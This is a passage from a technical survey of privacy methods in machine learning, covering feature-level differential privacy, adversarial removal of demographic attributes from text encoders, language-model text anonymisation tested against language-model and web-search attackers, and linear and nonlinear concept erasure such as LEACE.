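Mahloujifar and colleagues tested the method on Purchase100, a table of shoppers with 600 features and 100 classes. They treated the class and 100 of the features as public, and filled the other 500 features with random noise when computing the public loss. Accuracy was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than with full DP at every ε they tried, reaching 24.2% at ε = 4 and 46.8% at ε = 8. Pre-training on the public features and then switching to DP-SGD gave only 9.2% and 24.6% at the same ε values, so on this dataset most of the benefit came from splitting the loss.

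A sample of 50,000 Criteo records gave the opposite result. With the numerical features public and the categorical ones secret, the best approach was to pre-train on the public features and then run DP-SGD without splitting the loss. The overall benefit was also smaller, which makes sense because adding the public features to the secret ones raised accuracy only from 74% to 75%.

The most striking results are for image generators. The researchers treated a blurred copy of each training image as public and trained models to produce sharp ones. They measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. For the bedroom figures, they compared the generated images with the training images.

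| Training method | Animal faces, ε = 8 | Bedrooms, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred images only | 149.1 | 264.2 |
| Full DP | 286.7 | – |
| Blurred images first, then DP-SGD | 115.5 | 42.4 |
| Blurred images first, then the split loss | 101.9 | 43.2 |
| No privacy | 25.2 | 26.5 |

On the animal faces, a model trained without sharp images scored better than one trained on them with full DP. Much of the improvement over full DP thus comes from declaring the blurred images public, and the rest from the private training that followed. The bedroom model gained far more from private training, probably because it had three million training images. Splitting the loss made little difference on either dataset, and its small lead on animal faces may partly reflect an extra step that discarded blurry outputs.

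These experiments show that the method can work, but they don't establish a way to keep photographs private. A blurred face may still be recognisable, and Mahloujifar and colleagues advise against copying their choice of public features.

### Public labels, and public catalogues

For Purchase100, the label was public and some of the features were secret, the reverse of label DP. *Classification with Partially Private Features* (Shen, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives realistic examples of this setting. Court records show who was arrested again, and universities may publish who won a prize, but a study predicting these outcomes may use family income or confidential survey answers.

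Their algorithm builds on AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. In each round it trains one classifier on the public features and draws another at random for the secret features. The random draw doesn't depend on the data, so it reveals nothing about them, and the algorithm only has to add noise to that classifier's measured error rate. It keeps whichever of the two is further from 50% accuracy, since a classifier that is usually wrong becomes useful when its answers are reversed. The algorithm also limits the weight of each record so that one person can't change the measured error rate by much. On several datasets it was more accurate than both logistic regression on the public features alone and private logistic regression that treated all features as secret. It handles only yes-or-no predictions from linear classifiers.

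In other cases, the features are public but their link to a person is not. Anyone can look up a film's director and genre, but which films a person watched may be sensitive. In *Private Learning with Public Features*, Krichene, Mayoraz and colleagues (2023) therefore treat the film catalogue as public but keep secret which film each record refers to. Neighbouring datasets differ by the removal of one whole record, so the guarantee also hides whether someone took part.

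A public catalogue still helps with training. Their model gives each user and each film a vector of d numbers, and predicts the user's rating by multiplying the two vectors. Write u for a user's vector and y for the rating. With the user vectors held fixed and a squared error, the gradient for film j depends on private data only through two sums over the people who watched it:

A_j = sum of u·uᵀ, b_j = sum of y·u.

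The algorithm can add noise to these sums once and then take any number of steps with the public film features, because those steps are post-processing. The sums are also usually much smaller than the full gradient of the network that produces the film vectors. For linear regression, the error bound grows with the square root of the number of films instead of the number of public features, so the method helps when there are fewer films than features. The method gave the best private results at the time on two standard film recommendation tests.

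The table compares what may change between neighbouring datasets under each guarantee.

| Guarantee | Known or public features | Secret features | Label | Hides who took part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DP | May change | May change | May change | Yes |
| Label DP | Fixed | None: all features count as known | May change | No |
| Semi-sensitive features, as in Chua and colleagues | Fixed | May change | May change | No |
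| Private features with public labels, as in Shen and colleagues | Fixed | May change | Fixed | No |
| Public feature sets, as in Krichene and colleagues | Catalogue fixed, but a record's entry may change | May change | May change | Yes |

The ad network already knows which site showed the ad, so hiding that from it would be pointless. The guarantee of Krichene and colleagues is more suitable for a streaming service that wants to publish a model. Chua and colleagues left open how much this extra protection reduces accuracy.

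### When the public features give the secret away

Suppose the shop shows an ad that begins "You left something in your cart" only to people who did. The network knows which ad it served, so it also knows about the cart. Its model could be trained without the cart column, which would satisfy the guarantee for that column with ε = 0, but the choice of ad would still expose the secret.

The bound on attribute inference accounts for this, because b is the probability that the attacker's best guess from the public part is correct. If the ad determines the cart, b is 1 and there is nothing left to protect. Suppose instead that 90% of the people who see the ad left something in their cart. With ε = 0.5 for replacement, the model can raise the network's belief from 90% to at most 94%. The guarantee limits only this increase, not what the network can already infer from the ad.

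The network already had this information, so the model exposes nothing new. But a data holder may treat data as public even though outsiders did not have it, as with the X-rays in the hospital's competition. For example, a hospital might protect patients' blood pressure but let its model reveal their ages, which are correlated with blood pressure. Training the model can then expose new information about patients' blood pressure.

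*Integrating Feature Correlation in Differential Privacy with Applications in DP-ERM* (2026) addresses this problem. Its definition, CorrDP, protects the less sensitive columns too, but only as much as their correlation with the sensitive ones requires. For a training algorithm A, neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of outputs, it demands

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε/d) · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

where d is a number between 0 and 1. If the datasets differ in a sensitive feature, d is 1 and the condition is the usual one. If they differ only in less sensitive features, d measures how much that change would alter the distribution of the sensitive ones. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

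For example, income might be sensitive and home district less so. If 30% of people in one district and 60% in another have a high income, d is 0.3. With ε = 1 for income, the district gets a weaker guarantee of 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The district would get the same protection as income if it determined income exactly (d = 1), and no protection if the two were independent (d = 0).

The training algorithm is a version of DP-SGD that varies the noise by weight. In a linear model, the gradient for a weight depends mostly on the feature it multiplies, so weights for sensitive features get the usual noise. For any other weight, the noise variance is multiplied by its feature's distance, subject to a small minimum. A distance of 0.3 reduces the standard deviation of the noise by 45%. If 10 of 100 features are sensitive and the other 90 have an average distance of around 0.1, the theoretical error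 bound shrinks by a factor of about three. In a neural network, only the first layer can have less noise.

The experiments compared CorrDP with ordinary DP-SGD and with a method that ignores correlation and adds no noise for the less sensitive features. On census data from about 45,000 people, a model without privacy predicted with 83% accuracy whether a person earned more than $50,000. CorrDP lost less than four percentage points of accuracy for ε between 0.2 and 0.5. It did better than DP-SGD on this and three other real datasets, and usually came close to the method that ignores correlation. On the census data it beat that method, which may be chance, since CorrDP adds more noise.

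For the census data, the experiment followed Shen and colleagues in treating age, education and marital status as sensitive, and race and gender as less so. Shen and colleagues reason that voting and property records often reveal race and gender anyway. Even if that is true, people can have strong reasons to object when a model reveals their race. Neither definition specifies which columns deserve protection.

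### What building in correlation costs

CorrDP needs more noise than a method that leaves the less sensitive columns unprotected. It also gives up a main attraction of differential privacy, a proof that holds for any dataset, whatever population it came from. Whoever sets the noise must know how strongly the columns are correlated in the population. If they underestimate the correlation, the noise is too small and the stated guarantee doesn't hold.

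When the correlation is unknown, the algorithm can estimate it from the private data and add a safety margin. This doubles δ, and the proof needs assumptions about how accurate and stable the estimate is. Estimating the distances can take a lot of computation when there are many features. The training method also assumes that labels are public, so it can't protect the purchase in the ad example.

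Using total variation as the distance creates another problem, because it measures changes in probability in percentage points, while differential privacy limits changes in the odds. Suppose a rare illness affects 1% of people in one district and 0.01% in another. The distance between the districts is only 0.0099, so with ε = 1 the district gets a guarantee of about 101, which is no protection in practice. Yet a model that reveals the district could multiply the odds that someone is ill by about 100. If the illness were a column in the data, the effect of changing that column would be limited to a factor of 2.7 with ε = 1.

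## Training an encoder to hide race, gender and age in tweets

Feature DP needs a public part of each record, such as a photograph with the number plate blurred. If the secret is the race of a tweet's author, the tweet has no obvious public part. Word choice, spelling and grammar can suggest race, and deleting every hint would leave very little text. Adversarial removal keeps the tweet as it is and changes the vector that a neural network computes from it. The aim is a vector that still shows whether the tweet is cheerful without revealing the author's race, gender or age.

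Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested the method on Twitter data in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. Their concern was fairness. A system that helps set credit ratings or choose job applicants should not consider race or gender, even indirectly through the way an applicant writes.

### Three networks and a reversed gradient

The encoder h turns a tweet x into a vector h(x). A task classifier c uses this vector to predict the label y, and a training adversary adv uses the same vector to predict the sensitive attribute z. Let L be the log loss, also called cross-entropy. The adversary tries to minimise

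L(adv(h(x)), z),

while the encoder and the task classifier try to minimise

L(c(h(x)), y) − λ · L(adv(h(x)), z).

The minus sign rewards the encoder when the adversary does badly, and λ sets the size of that reward.

A gradient-reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015, makes it possible to train the encoder and the adversary toward opposing goals in one ordinary training run. The layer passes the encoder's vector to the adversary unchanged, but during backpropagation it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before passing it to the encoder. The adversary therefore learns to guess better from the current vectors, while the encoder learns to produce vectors that make it guess worse.

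Suppose raising one number in the vector would help both networks, with a gradient of −0.5 for the task and −0.2 for the adversary. With λ = 1, the encoder receives −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, so it still raises the number, but by less than it would for the task alone. With λ = 3, it receives −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1 and lowers the number.

The method adds no noise, so accuracy can stay high. In Elazar and Goldberg's main experiments, the task classifier lost at most 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. Nobody has to list the words that suggest race, because the adversary is trained on the whole vector. Complete removal would also prevent the inferences from general patterns that differential privacy allows. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) adds that methods based on differential privacy often need too much computation for complex modern networks.

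The method has uses besides privacy. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) uses it to predict the age of mice from gene activity. The adversary discourages the encoder from relying on attributes such as tissue type, so that the predictions work better on data from other experiments.

This training can hide a sensitive attribute only from people who see the vector or the predictions but not the tweet. Whoever trains the encoder also needs to know that attribute for the training records.

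### What a later attacker recovered

For race, Elazar and Goldberg took 166,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets from a much larger collection. Its creators had estimated each user's race from location and wording, so "race" in this data is close to a measure of dialect and unusually easy to predict from text. For age and gender, they used a similar number of tweets by 436 users whose details other researchers had checked by hand. They split each attribute into two groups: black or white, male or female, and under 35 or 35 and over.

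The encoder had one of two harmless tasks, predicting either a tweet's mood or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The researchers inferred mood from emojis, which they then removed from the text. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time for every task and attribute.

After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new network, the later attacker, to predict the attribute from the encoder's vectors. The table compares this attacker's accuracy with that of a network trained to predict the attribute directly from the tweets.

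| Task and attribute | Directly from tweets | From an ordinary encoder | After adversarial removal | Task accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood, race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The ordinary encoders picked up race, gender and age although their tasks did not require it. Adversarial removal reduced this leakage by more than half for race in the mood task, but only slightly for gender.

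During training, the removal had looked complete. In the mood task, the adversary's accuracy settled around 50% and was 49.0% after 50 passes over the data. The later attacker reached 56.0% with the same architecture and the same tweets, so a bigger network or more data can't explain its success. It did have the advantage of learning from an encoder that no longer changed. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%.

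Leakage was higher when the task and the attribute were related, as they often are in practice. Elazar and Goldberg built a version of the race data in which each mood had an 80:20 split between the two groups. They still trained and tested the attacker on balanced data, so that it couldn't succeed by recognising the mood. The attacker's accuracy was 73.5% without adversarial removal and 60.6% with it.

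### Bigger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the training adversary. They gave it up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, raised λ from 1 to as much as 5, or trained the encoder against several adversaries with different random starting weights. The table shows the later attacker's lowest accuracy under each approach, for race on the mood task and for gender and age on the mentions task.

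| Training adversary | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Heavier weight | 57.3% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Two to five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

These are the best results from several settings, and other settings gave worse ones. With 5,000 hidden units, the later attacker predicted age with 60.2% accuracy, higher than with no removal. The setting that reduced the attacker's accuracy on age the most, to 53.2%, also lowered task accuracy by nearly six points. With λ = 5 the mood classifier did no better than guessing, and with ten adversaries the task became impossible to train. Combining the approaches didn't help, nor did restarting the adversary at intervals or giving it more layers.

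Someone building such a system could choose a setting by training a new attacker on each finished encoder, but this only shows which encoder best resists that kind of attacker.

### Where the information survived

One possible explanation was that the encoder had overfitted, removing race from the training tweets but not from new ones. Elazar and Goldberg checked this by training attackers on 90% of the training tweets and testing them on the other 10%. The attackers would have scored 50% if the encoder had removed race from the training tweets completely. They scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, which means the encoder had left much of the information even in the training tweets.

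The encoder had a word table, which gives each word a vector, and an LSTM, a network that reads these vectors in order and keeps a running summary. To find out which part leaked, the researchers swapped parts between an ordinary encoder and a protected one trained against five adversaries. The attacker scored 67.8% with the protected word table and the ordinary LSTM, but 59.3% with the ordinary word table and the protected LSTM, so most of the leakage came from the way the LSTM combined the words.

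The word table still contributed, possibly in part because of rare words. A word that appears only a few times in training gets few updates, so the adversary has little chance to remove its association with one group. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by repeating the experiment with ten random starting points and comparing the tweets on which the attackers agreed with those on which they split evenly. Words found only in the tweets where the attackers agreed were significantly rarer in the training data. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since rare words may simply be more distinctive of a dialect.

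An overall accuracy of 56% is a poor guide to an individual's risk because it can include a minority of authors whose race is fairly easy to infer. In the same test, at least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 (82%). Many of these tweets contained dialect spellings such as "Bestfrand" or constructions such as "Going over Bae house".

### Rewarding uncertainty instead of error

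The standard objective rewards the encoder when the adversary is wrong, but consistently wrong predictions also reveal the attribute. If the adversary labels nearly all men as women and women as men, an attacker can infer gender by reversing its predictions.

*Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) gives an example with three classes, of which the first is correct. One adversary assigns them probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5, and another assigns 0.33 to each. The standard objective rates the two as equally private because the correct class has the same probability in both, even though the first adversary has learned something about the other two classes and the second has learned nothing.

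Their alternative, maximum-entropy adversarial learning, trains the adversary as before but changes the encoder's goal. If q is the adversary's list of probabilities for the m possible classes, the encoder and the task classifier now minimise

L(c(h(x)), y) + λ · (log m − H(q)), where H(q) = −(sum of q_k log q_k over all classes k).

The entropy H(q) is largest, at log m, when the adversary gives all m classes equal probability. The term in brackets is then zero, which is the best value for the encoder. This part of the objective doesn't use the true attribute, so the encoder can also learn from records where that attribute is unknown.

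Roy and Boddeti prove that for any fixed encoder, the best adversary outputs the true probability of each class given the vector. Against such an adversary, the old and new objectives are equivalent, because the average of −log q for the correct class then equals the average entropy. The change therefore matters only when the adversary is imperfect, as it always is in practice. In a simple linear example, training with the new objective converged, while training with the old one could circle around the solution without reaching it.

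In tests with later attackers, the gains varied. On photographs of faces under five kinds of lighting, the attacker identified the lighting 57% of the time with the standard method and 40% with maximum entropy, and both encoders recognised the person equally well. On German credit records, the attacker's accuracy for gender fell from 80.2% to 72.7%. However, Klein and Nabi's comparison, which takes its figures from earlier papers, lists 57% and 80% for maximum entropy on these two datasets, which would mean no improvement. On US census records, the attacker's accuracy fell from 67.7% to 65.5%, but about two thirds of the people in that dataset are men, so always guessing "man" would do as well.

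Klein and Nabi's method is meant to make the adversary confuse mainly similar classes, which are the hardest to tell apart anyway. On CIFAR-100, the encoder had to reveal which of 20 broad groups an image belonged to and hide which of the group's five classes it showed. Accuracy on the groups was 82%, against 70% with ordinary entropy, and in both cases the attacker identified the class 16% of the time. With group accuracy at 82%, the attacker could hardly do worse, because picking one of the group's five classes at random would be right about 16% of the time.

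On photographs of celebrities, an attacker could name the person in 75% of cases when the encoder was trained without an adversary, and in 0.7% when it was trained with Klein and Nabi's method. An attacker network with about twice the capacity succeeded in 0.9% of cases. The result is strong, but Klein and Nabi acknowledge that no such test can guarantee protection against every unseen attacker.

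### Newer tests on faces and voices

Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* and found a much worse result for gradient reversal. They trained encoders to send a compressed version of a photograph or recording over a noisy channel. The receiver had to classify whether a face was smiling or which word a speaker had said. Attackers then tried to infer the person's gender from the face, or which of ten groups of similar-sounding speakers the voice belonged to.

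| Encoder | Attacker's accuracy: gender | Attacker's accuracy: speaker group |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 56.9% | 23.3% |
| Gradient reversal | 70.6% | 28.3% |
| Maximum entropy | 57.0% | 24.1% |
| LEAPSC, the paper's method | 54.8% | 22.6% |
| Simple guess without the encoder's output | 58.0% | 25.1% |

Gradient reversal made both attributes easier to infer than they were without protection. The paper doesn't explain why. The encoder may have kept changing how it represented the attributes so that the current adversary couldn't predict them, which made them easier for a newly trained attacker to infer.

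The attacker scored below the simple guess on all the other encoders. An attacker can always make that guess, so scores below it reflect the attacker's weakness and are poor evidence of which encoder contains less information. Eid and colleagues therefore also trained a larger attacker for ten times as long on the faces. With this attacker, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 57.1% for maximum entropy but fell from 55.2% to 53.5% for LEAPSC, which combines adversarial training with repeated linear erasure and a limit on how much information the encoder can send. The limit may matter most, because switching off all of LEAPSC's privacy terms left the original attacker's accuracy unchanged.

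### One language model rewrites, another attacks

An encoder's vectors are useful only to software built for them. Someone who wants to post a comment or publish an interview needs readable text. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, apply the idea of an adversary to the text itself:

1. A language model tries to infer the author's attributes, such as age, location or income, and explains which clues it used.
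2. A second model rewrites the text to remove or blur those clues.
3. The two repeat these steps on the new version until the attacker finds nothing more or they reach a set number of rounds.

*Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) calls this the "prevailing paradigm" for anonymising text. *AgentStealth* (2025) describes a later system of this type and gives the example of a writer who mentions "travelling with my husband". The system first changed this to "travelling with a partner", which still suggested a relationship. Its next rewrite contained only a general remark about the value of relationships.

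Ordinary anonymisation software searches for names, addresses and similar details, but misses clues that only make sense with background knowledge. For example, Staab and colleagues quote a comment whose author walked past a stadium after final exams to see the "left shark". The shark reference places the author in Glendale, Arizona, where a dancer in a shark costume became famous at the 2015 Super Bowl.

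In a test of the method on comments by 426 Reddit users, GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the known attributes from the original comments, 66.3% after treatment with a commercial tool from Microsoft, and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. GPT-4 anonymised better in two rounds with the attacker's feedback than in five rounds without it.

Some of the remaining correct guesses relied on stereotypes. A comment about lipstick shades may lead a model to guess that the author is a woman even after every direct reference to gender is removed. Precise details were easier to hide. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city in 1.3% of cases and the right country in 46.1%.

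The rewriting also changed what people had said. In a study with 50 participants, ratings of how well the text kept its meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.79 after one round of rewriting to 0.67 after three. The Microsoft tool, which replaces details with tags or symbols, scored 0.47.

GPT-4 was both the critic during rewriting and the final attacker, which is like testing an encoder only against the adversary it was trained with. Staab and colleagues also tried other final attackers and found the GPT-4 results representative, but they say the method cannot guarantee anonymity against an attacker that is more capable or has more background knowledge.

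### What a newer attacker recovered

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, used a newer model, GLM-5, to attack rewritten comments by invented people. They compared their own system with Staab and colleagues' method, run with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the rewriter. GRASP trains a small model that runs on the user's computer, so private text doesn't have to go to an outside company. The table shows how often GLM-5 guessed correctly on 500 texts with especially subtle clues.

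| Attribute | Original text | Rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5 | GRASP, most private version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 90.8% | 11.8% | 12.0% |
| Location | 89.1% | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| Occupation | 62.4% | 26.5% | 11.7% |
| Gender | 100% | 57.1% | 50.0% |
| Marital status | 90.7% | 68.0% | 52.7% |
| Education | 83.4% | 67.4% | 41.7% |
| Age | 91.2% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
| Income | 52.0% | 52.9% | 45.7% |
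| All attributes | 78.1% | 45.4% | 33.2% |
| Meaning kept (judged by GLM-5) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

Both systems hid places well, probably because a few specific words usually reveal them. Age and education were much harder to hide, perhaps because they affect a person's writing as a whole, as dialect does in the tweets. GRASP hid more than Claude, but by the judge's score it lost almost two thirds of the meaning.

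GRASP learns by trial and error, writing several versions of a text that a fixed copy of an earlier model scores for privacy and usefulness. Penalising only correct guesses by this internal attacker led the system to disguise clues just enough to mislead it, and GLM-5 could still use them. Penalising every confident guess, right or wrong, led the system to delete the clues instead. Maximum-entropy learning makes the same change for encoders. In GRASP, the change lowered GLM-5's accuracy on the harder texts from 43.0% to 37.7%, but the rewrites also became less useful, so heavier editing may explain part of the gain.

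### Attackers that can search the web

Hiding eight attributes doesn't necessarily hide a person's identity, because an unusual project or career may be enough to find someone online. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) used 53 real interviews about AI at work. A language model with web search had apparently identified the people interviewed. After software removed names and similar details, three such attackers still identified 26 to 40 of the 53 people. After the interviews were rewritten using the method of Staab and colleagues, the attackers identified 10 to 12.

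The rewritten interviews kept 66% of the details a researcher might want, measured by the share of links between a person's background and their statements that another model could recover. Li and colleagues' own system first uses web search to find which details make each person identifiable, then rewrites only the risky passages. It kept 72% to 76% of the details, and the attackers identified at most seven people.

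In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built a larger test from 822 invented interviews based on the public profiles of real people, so the correct answers are known. The best attackers identified nearly half of the people. In a sample of interviews whose subjects attackers could identify, masking names and other named entities still left 85.3% identifiable by at least one attacker. Replacing revealing facts with plausible false ones halved the average success rate, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still identified the person.

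Li and colleagues also tested a rewriting method with a differential privacy guarantee for each token, which is a word or part of a word. At ε = 10 per token, the attackers identified nobody because the rewriting destroyed the content, including all the useful details. At ε = 140, the text kept 59% of those details and the attackers identified between four and ten people. Neither setting gives a meaningful guarantee for a whole interview, because the privacy losses add up. Even at ε = 10 per token, the total for 1,000 tokens is 10,000.

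## Erasing an attribute from every linear classifier: LEACE

Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder to hide race from one adversary, but a new adversary could still detect it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that removal can succeed against every linear attacker. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, edits the vectors that a trained network produces, so the network doesn't need to be retrained.

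### Why equal averages are enough

Let x be a person's vector and z the attribute to hide, such as gender. A linear classifier computes the scores b + Ax, one for each value of z, and training chooses b and A to make the average loss small. The vectors are linearly guarded if no choice of b and A has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, which ignores x. This must hold for every loss that is convex in the scores, including log loss and squared error.

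Belrose and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when the average vector is the same for every value of z.

Suppose first that women and men have the same average vector. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within each group is at least the loss at that group's average score. Because the classifier is linear, each group's average score is the score of its average vector, so both groups have the same average score. The classifier therefore does no better than one that gives everybody this score.

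Now suppose the averages m₁ (women) and m₀ (men) differ, and let p be the share of women. Start a logistic regression at the best constant guess, with all weights at zero. The gradient of the log loss with respect to the weights is

−p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

This isn't zero, so a small step towards m₁ − m₀ lowers the loss and the constant guess was not the best available.

Equal averages also mean that no coordinate of x has any covariance with z, so an eraser only has to remove those covariances.

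### The formula

Write μ for the average vector of the whole dataset and Σ for the covariance matrix of x. The LEACE formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

It works in three steps:

1. Subtract μ and multiply by W, the inverse square root of Σ. This "whitens" the data, so that every direction has variance 1 and different directions are uncorrelated.
2. Apply P, which keeps only the directions in which the whitened data covary with z. An attribute with k values has at most k − 1 of them.
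3. Multiply by W⁺, which undoes the whitening, and subtract the result from x.

For two groups whose averages differ by d, and an invertible Σ, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d].

LEACE therefore moves each vector along d by an amount that depends on the vector. It needs z to calculate d, but afterwards it can edit the vectors of people whose gender is unknown.

Earlier methods deleted the direction d with an orthogonal projection, which often changes the data more than necessary. Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first, a, is 1 or −1 at random and unrelated to gender. The second is a + z, where z is 1 for women and −1 for men. The averages for women and men differ only in the second number, so an orthogonal projection sets that number to zero, which makes the average squared change 2. LEACE replaces it with a, which makes the average squared change 1.

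LEACE multiplies x by a matrix and adds a constant. Among all edits of this form that make the group averages equal, it changes x the least in average squared distance. The same edit is the smallest for every distance that comes from an inner product, so it doesn't depend on how much weight each coordinate gets. But an edit that is small by these measures may still remove something useful.

### What the 2023 experiments found

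Belrose and colleagues removed gender from the vectors that BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, produced for short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance. A classifier that predicted the person's profession was 79.3% accurate on the original vectors and 77.3% accurate on the edited ones.

They also measured fairness as the gap between how often the classifier recognised women's professions and men's. The typical gap fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points. Refitting the classifier to the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 15.8 points. This is compatible with the theorem, because LEACE makes the average vectors for women and men equal overall, not within each profession.

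A second experiment tested how much language models rely on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. The researchers removed this information before every layer of a model, fitting each eraser after applying the earlier ones, because each edit changes what later layers receive. They compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced. SAL finds the directions of x that covary most with the attribute and deletes them by orthogonal projection, without whitening. If it deletes every direction that covaries with the attribute, it also guarantees linear guardedness. The table shows prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

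| Model | No edit | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

LEACE did much less damage than SAL, although both satisfy the same theorem. LEACE still left Pythia 12B worse at predicting text than a table of word frequencies.

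### What the theorem leaves open on new data

The group averages are exactly equal only in the data used to calculate them. In another sample from the same population, they will differ slightly, and over hundreds of coordinates the small differences add up.

Suppose vectors have 768 numbers, as BERT's do, and both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance. If LEACE estimates d from 10,000 people in each group, the sampling error leaves enough difference for the best linear classifier to be right about 58% of the time on new people. With a million people in each group, accuracy falls to about 51%. The theorem doesn't rule out such a classifier, though an attacker would need a lot of fresh data to find it.

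### Two coin tosses and their exclusive-or

Let the representation be two fair coin tosses, a and b, each 0 or 1. Let the attribute z be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they agree.

When z is 0, the vector is (0, 0) or (1, 1), with an average of (½, ½). When z is 1, it is (0, 1) or (1, 0), and the average is again (½, ½). The vectors are linearly guarded from the start, so P is zero and LEACE returns every vector unchanged. Yet a network with two hidden units recovers z perfectly:

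| a | b | z | h₁ = max(0, a + b) | h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1) | Output: h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Even a linear rule can beat chance here, since predicting z = 1 whenever a + b exceeds ½ is right in three cases out of four. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Under log loss, a confident mistake on (1, 1) raises the loss by at least as much as the three correct answers lower it, so logistic regression predicts 50% for everyone. LEACE therefore stops all linear classifiers trained and scored with a convex loss, but not an attacker who searches for the line with the most correct answers.

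### Erasing products and other nonlinear features

The product ab reveals information about the exclusive-or, since its average is ½ when z is 0 and 0 when z is 1. An eraser that also equalised the averages of such products would defeat more attackers. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to polynomial classifiers. If the groups have the same average for every product of up to N coordinates, classifiers that are polynomials of degree N can't beat a constant guess under a convex loss.

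The exclusive-or of N + 1 coin tosses meets this condition for every N, but a network with one hidden layer can still compute it.

Their exact eraser for N = 2 also has a practical problem. It applies a different transformation to each group, so it needs each vector's group label, and the transformation itself can add new information about the group. When they used it to remove the class from CIFAR-10 images, two modern types of image network eventually reached a lower loss than on the original images, an effect Quirke and Belrose call "backfiring".

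Shao and colleagues had already extended their method to nonlinear attackers with a kernel version, kSAL. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two vectors as an inner product in a larger space of features. For the kernel (1 + xᵀx′)², those features include every product of two coordinates. kSAL removes directions in this larger space.

They tested both versions on the vectors of 15,000 English words, half associated with men and half with women. After SAL removed two directions, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 50.2%, but nonlinear classifiers could still predict it after SAL removed 30. With kSAL, removing two directions reduced the accuracy of classifiers that used the same kernel to 50.2% or less.

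That protection is specific to the kernel. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that kSAL stops only attackers that are linear in the chosen feature space, and others can exploit nonlinear patterns within it. When they attacked several earlier erasers with a range of nonlinear classifiers, even the best eraser left accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above a constant guess. For both kSAL and SAL, the covariances are exactly zero only in the data used to fit them.

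### Aiming for full independence

If the edited vector is statistically independent of the attribute, no attacker can learn the attribute from it. Several recent methods aim for independence by minimising an estimate of the remaining dependence.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for an orthogonal projection that makes the whole distribution of vectors the same for each group. Their method, LEOPARD, removes more if it keeps fewer dimensions. In the coin example, it could keep a and drop b.

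Obliviator, a method by Akbari and colleagues, trains a series of encoders to minimise HSIC, a measure of how strongly smooth nonlinear functions of the vector and the attribute can correlate. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero for the whole population only if the vector and the attribute are independent.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) also penalises HSIC, but adds a decoder that must rebuild the original vector from the edited one and the true attribute. The encoder therefore has to keep everything except the attribute, which the decoder receives separately. In the example of the two coins, the encoder could keep a, and the decoder could work out b from a and z.

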